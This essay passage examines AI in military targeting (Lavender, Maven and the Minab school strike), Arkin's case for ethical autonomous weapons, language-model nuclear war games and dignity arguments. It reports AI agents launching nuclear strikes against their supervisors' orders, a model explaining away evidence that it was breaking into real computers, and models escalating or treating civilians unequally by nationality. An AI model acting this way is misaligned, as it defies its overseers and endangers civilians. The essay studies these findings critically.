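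Training can also make soldiers trust the machine more, as it did with the Patriot crews. Soldiers are probably less easily swayed by the machine than online volunteers when they can see the target and have noticed the machine making mistakes, but there is little reason to expect this when the target is out of sight and their superiors want speed.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a program Israel's military used in the war in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their claims. Lavender's list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

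According to Abraham's account, reprinted by Longreads (2024), the military gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the list without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, a second system, "Where's Daddy?", helped the military attack people on the list when they were at home with their families.

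If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 isn't a count of deaths. The 10% must refer to people on the list, not everyone scored, because a 10% error rate across Gaza's more than two million people would have produced a far longer list. An officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

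Checking that a target is male removes women from the list, but it can't detect a man who was listed by mistake. The data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune, and most of them would presumably have passed this check.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to a longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, nobody may rely on Lavender alone. An analyst has to examine the intelligence independently, an authorised officer has to approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack after assessing the expected harm to civilians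 in each case.

The two accounts can both be partly true. Rules may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The military's statements describe the rules but do not include how long reviews took or how many proposed targets analysts rejected. But the accounts conflict over whether the system is a database that only organises existing intelligence or a program that scores the whole population, so one side must be wrong on that point. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

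Automation bias is a poor explanation for what Abraham's sources describe, since the officers reportedly knew the error rate. They told Abraham that they spent so little time on each target because the list was long and most people on it were unimportant. If so, commanders had accepted the errors in advance, and an officer with 20 seconds had little left to decide. Moral disengagement is therefore a more likely explanation, though the evidence is the officers' own recollections, and people who have turned against a policy may remember it as worse than it was.

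### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another would have 86 seconds for each. Several teams working in parallel would have longer:

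| Teams reviewing around the clock | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The number of teams is not public, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war began, perhaps after weeks of study. The pace therefore doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but it does mean the military needed a great many reviewers, a lot of work done beforehand, or very short reviews. Reviewing targets beforehand is also risky, because a building's use can change before the attack.

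One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these causes remain unconfirmed.

The three reported causes belong to different stages. Outdated intelligence is a fault in the data, and it can mislead a careful reviewer as easily as a careless one. If a file lists a school as a military building, rereading the file won't reveal the error, but newer information would, such as a recent image or a call to someone who knows the town. If people gave warnings and others ignored them, that newer information may have existed, and the failure was human. Reliance on AI could have made both problems worse by making an old record look like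 a new finding, but nobody has shown publicly that this happened at Minab.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true, but it is not very reassuring while the Pentagon's findings are secret. Software can also work as designed and still help people attack the wrong building. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike, a few weeks after the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon began. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

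Amodei's first point doesn't settle much, because a human decision is only as good as the time and information behind it. Witnesses similarly warned Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a company can't tell whether its own model contributed to a strike, outsiders have little chance of finding out how much judgement the person who approved the strike exercised.

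### How software could improve checking

Defenders of these tools argue that the tools make analysts more careful. The IDF says they reduce the risk of error by bringing together sources an analyst might otherwise miss. This is plausible, because an analyst without software may overlook a report that contradicts the rest of the file, or be too tired to search for it. An army could also use software to look for reasons not to attack, for instance by flagging an old photograph or a school on the same street.

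Whether approval replaces judgement depends largely on how the army uses the time that software saves. If an analyst used to spend two hours gathering documents and one hour judging them, and software does the gathering in a minute, the analyst could spend all three hours on judgement. The army could instead demand three times as many targets.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance on AI in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. But the volunteers in the Holbrook team's own experiments had already answered, with no time limit, before the robot gave its view, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's survey also answered first. Thinking first probably helps only if people also have some evidence of how often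 the machine is wrong.

An army could test the defenders' claim by giving the same past cases, with known answers, to analysts with and without the software, under realistic time pressure. It could also insert false targets into analysts' normal work and count how many they catch before anyone can act on them. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

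Counting how often analysts reject a proposed target would not be enough. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong.

| What the reviewers do | Targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Reject one in ten at random | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Catch 70% of the wrong targets and reject 5% of the right ones | 115 | 30 | 3% |

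The last two groups reject almost the same number of targets, but only the last one makes the list more accurate. The army can tell them apart only by knowing which targets were wrong, and for real attacks that means investigating afterwards who was killed. Such investigations are slow, and in enemy territory they may be impossible until the fighting ends. The army could tell the groups apart within weeks by planting false targets.

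## Whether machines would show less restraint than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that machines might one day kill more humanely than people do. The US Army's research office funded part of his work, as Arkin acknowledged in a later essay. His argument has four steps:

1. Soldiers commit many of their crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge.
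2. Machines have none of these emotions.
3. Engineers can build machines that follow the laws of war.
4. Machines could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Arkin expects a machine that behaves better than soldiers in the same situation, though not perfectly. He also wrote that it was too early to say whether anyone could build one.

His main evidence about soldiers is a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team interviewed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The survey was the first of the Army's yearly mental health assessments to ask about battlefield ethics.

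| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
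| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants themselves, either by needlessly damaging Iraqi property or by needlessly hitting or kicking someone. The true figure may be higher, since some people may not have admitted to it, but the 10% combines property damage with violence and doesn't cover unlawful killing.

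### How much of the harm comes from anger

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as troops with low levels. This gives Arkin limited support. Suppose a third of the troops are very angry and mistreat people exactly twice as often as the rest. If the overall rate is 10%, the rate is 15% among the angry troops and 7.5% among the others. If the angry troops behaved like the others, the overall rate would fall to 7.5%. However large the angry group is, calming it to that level would remove at most half of the mistreatment.

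A machine with no anger might do better than the calmer troops. But the survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment, because heavy combat was associated with both.

Leadership may matter as much. A third of the Marines and more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat non-combatants. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, blamed senior civilian leaders who had urged commanders to "take the gloves off". The Army responded by developing new ethics training. If poor leadership is a large part of the problem, it would still cause trouble after robots were introduced, and better leaders could reduce the problem without them.

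Arkin lists many reasons why armed forces kill civilians. Some are emotional, such as revenge, and others are calculated, such as punishing a population, looting, gaining a military advantage or wiping out an ethnic group. He writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true of the machine, but its users can still think this way. The Russian drone pilots around Kherson were carrying out a policy, and a government with the same policy could assign the task to machines that feel no hatred.

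### What machines lack and what they may inherit

Arkin's best point is that a robot need not shoot out of fear. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may die if he waits to find out who is in it. A robot can wait, because its army can accept losing it, and this would save lives even if the robot were no better than the soldier at recognising a threat. The advantage is smaller for an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left, and it disappears if commanders program an expensive robot to protect itself.

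He also hopes that machines will avoid a mental error called scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. This error may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. But the AI model Claude Mythos 5 made a similar error when it explained away evidence that it was breaking into real computers.

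General-purpose models learn from human writing and may pick up human partiality from it. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) presented models with a scenario in which an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of their own country's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never attacked in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but it attacked in 13 of 32 when they were French and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The models from the other four companies attacked most of the time regardless of nationality.

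This was one blogger's informal test, and the same company's Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. A machine that treated foreigners this unequally would fail Arkin's standard, even though it felt no hatred.

### Rules that a machine would have to apply

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They also prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Arkin calls turning such rules into software "daunting".

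The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains why a machine may struggle to identify lawful targets. A civilian who takes part in the fighting can become one, but under Red Cross guidelines the person's actions must do enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. A camera can record what someone is doing, but the purpose has to be inferred from the situation. Insurgents burying their dead, for example, are not preparing an attack, and a child with a rifle may have been forced to carry it.

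Sharkey also describes Noel Sharkey's distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that would kill the fewest children near a school, and the hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack there.

Recognition has improved greatly since Arkin wrote. A general-purpose model can often tell a burial from an ambush in a photograph, but the drones in Ukraine run much simpler programs. No public test shows a model distinguishing fighters from civilians in combat as well as soldiers do. Better recognition doesn't solve the hard problem, because experienced commanders and lawyers disagree about the answer. A weapon that attacks only warships far from other shipping could largely avoid both problems.

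Even if all this worked, it would not mean the machine should decide alone. Software could block a soldier's doubtful shots without being able to fire any itself, so either the soldier or the software could prevent a shot. Arkin similarly proposes that robots working beside soldiers could report crimes. That might be useful, given how many troops in the survey said they would not report a comrade.

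### Mercy and refusal

Human Rights Watch argues that emotions also hold soldiers back. It says that people feel compassion, and that most have an innate resistance to killing that machines can't share. The evidence for an innate resistance is weak, as the dispute over Marshall's firing figures showed, but people can feel compassion without one. The lawyer Bonnie Docherty writes in *Killer robots* (2016) that people can "feel the emotional weight of harming another individual", and that this can limit killing.

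Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes a girl of about five or six who walked around his team with some goats in Afghanistan in 2004 while she reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A machine constrained only by the law might have fired. Its designers could forbid attacks on children, but they would also have to think of the other cases in which a decent person holds fire.

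Nobody knows how often soldiers hold their fire when they could lawfully shoot, because armies don't count those cases. Without that count, the Army's survey of its troops about mistreatment can't show whether soldiers' emotions cause more civilian deaths than they prevent.

Soldiers can also refuse criminal orders, and some have refused when rulers told them to fire on their own people. A machine without safeguards would carry out criminal orders just as it would lawful ones.

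A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Let *p* be the share of unlawful killings that come from soldiers' emotions, and assume that the rest follow orders. Let *r* be the share of ordered killings that soldiers prevent by refusing. Suppose that machines replace all the soldiers, obey every order and make no mistakes of their own. The emotional killings disappear, but the ordered ones increase by a factor of 1 / (1 − *r*). The total falls only if

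*p* > *r*

Suppose soldiers unlawfully kill 100 people, and refusals prevent a quarter of the killings that commanders order. If 40 of the 100 deaths come from emotion, the other 60 come from orders, and soldiers refused to carry out another 20 ordered killings. Machines would carry out all 80 ordered killings but none of those that come from emotion, so the total would fall from 100 to 80. If only 20 deaths come from emotion, the other 80 come from about 107 ordered killings, and machines would kill more people than the soldiers did.

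Nobody has measured *p* or *r*, and they surely differ between armies. Arkin's machine would do the most good in an army whose commanders seldom order crimes. His argument is much weaker for an army that kills civilians as policy, and such an army is also the least likely to install his safeguards.

### Killing without anger

Renic and Schwarz dispute the idea that calm killing is more humane in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic. Its organisers sorted people into categories and made killing routine, which devalued the victims and left the killers little room for moral judgement. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would do the same, because the software attacks whoever matches a profile and leaves the user little to decide.

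The Holocaust is the clearest example of such a system. In July 1942 a German police battalion shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów, in occupied Poland. The commander had offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part, and about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped partway through. The SS turned to gas partly because shooting people face to face distressed the killers.

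The organisers evidently saw that distress as an obstacle, which supports Renic and Schwarz. But it was a weak obstacle, since at least 80% of the shooters carried on. Hatred of Jews also drove the people who planned the Holocaust and many of those who carried it out. In Rwanda in 1994, killers incited by radio broadcasts murdered hundreds of thousands of people, many with machetes. These cases show that taking anger out of killing doesn't make it humane, but not that armies kill more people when they are calm.

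### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The simple software in most autonomous drones has no restraint to measure, but researchers can present a general-purpose AI model with a dilemma and record what it does. Most of these experiments simulate nuclear crises, so they are more relevant to how a model might advise a government than to how it would behave at a checkpoint.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment with now-obsolete models, including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The models acted for invented countries and could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all of them escalated at first and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also describes a later study in which AI agents launched nuclear strikes against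 their supervisors' orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

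| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so one more case would change a percentage by seven points. Behaviour also depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

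The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. To simulate accidents, Payne's game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and this produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne describes GPT-5.2 as willing to wage all-out war.

### Why the games are poor forecasts

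Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each model also received a profile of the leader it was playing, and one of these leaders was an unpredictable risk-taker. A model that used nuclear weapons under these rules may have been playing the game well.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from a game's goals rather than the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing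 from a list, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

If they are right, this is only partly reassuring. Governments in a crisis do have goals, and they would probably give those goals to a model that advised them.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats far more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about language models from such games, but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

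A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models about 380,000 multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22%.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in nearly half of the games (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%). The remaining gap, from 48% to 95%, probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and each side's reactions to the other.

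The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models were more or less restrained than human advisers. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

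*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether models would launch an unnecessary nuclear strike. In one version, the model's side was certain to win without the strike, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons. When the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When the prompt was in Japanese, Sonnet never launched.

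In English, Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 trials in which its reasoning used moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model may have produced both together. Touchent presented the task as an academic game, told the models to win, and deliberately left out any mention of victims, so a model that launched may have treated the task as only a game. Even so, commanders could not rely on restraint that depends on the language of the prompt.

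*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says such models are useful for exploring how a crisis might develop, but not for predicting how it will end. Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view in *Position*, arguing that no war game that uses language models should inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may both play a side and rule on what happens next, so its wording can decide the outcome.

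### Whether death by machine violates dignity

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that taking a life requires a considered human judgement, which nobody may delegate to a machine. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, argues that a machine reduces its target to an object to be destroyed and leaves the target no one to ask for mercy. He adds that the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

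The philosopher Robert Sparrow looks for the basis of this intuition in the respect that soldiers owe even their enemies. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concludes that its theoretical basis is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

The argument from dignity is harder to accept when the machine would kill fewer civilians. Suppose an army is going to attack a headquarters in a town of 1,000 civilians. A piloted attack would kill 10 of them on average, and an autonomous one would kill 4. Each resident's risk of death is therefore 1% with the pilot and 0.4% with the machine, so a resident who wanted to survive would choose the machine. If the army sends the pilot out of respect for the residents' dignity, six more of them would die on average.

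Heyns could reply that dignity is a right, that an army may not violate it to reduce deaths, and that nobody would be accountable for the four deaths the machine caused. Asaro could reply that the duty to judge belongs to the attacker, so the residents can't waive it. Both replies are consistent, but accepting either would require a great sacrifice from the six.

The objection also applies less to the residents than to the officers in the headquarters. The machine selects the officers as targets, while the residents die by accident whether a pilot or a machine attacks. An absolute ban would therefore let more civilians die so that a pilot rather than a machine kills the enemy officers. Someone who gives dignity great but limited weight could reject the machine when the two weapons are about equally safe and accept it when it is much safer. Many of the Americans who switched to the safer drone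 in the 2023 survey experiment may have reasoned this way.

Bombs and mines raise a different difficulty for the dignity argument, because they don't recognise the value of a life either. A defender can answer that a person chose the bomb's target. This answer works for a bomb aimed at a particular building, but less well for an artillery barrage across a wood, where the gunners don't know who is there. It doesn't work for a landmine, which may kill someone years after the person who laid it has died. The defender can accept that mines violate dignity too. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because the mines kill so many civilians.

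Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. For example, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen objects that the attackers are safe while their targets face more danger, which is equally true of a piloted drone or a cruise missile. The word "dignity" also has several meanings. Heyns draws on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights in some of his work and on the philosopher Immanuel Kant in others, and a diplomat who accepts one account need not accept the other. Sharkey supports a ban but concludes that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, and should also argue that the machines can't follow the laws of war and make wars more likely.

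A campaigner could reply that those arguments might stop applying. Software may become able to tell civilians from fighters, and a treaty based on its mistakes would then lose its justification. Of the three objections, only dignity would still apply to a weapon that never hit the wrong person and never made a war more likely. Sharkey doubts that anyone will build such a weapon, because she thinks following the laws of war takes real moral understanding, which machines may never have.
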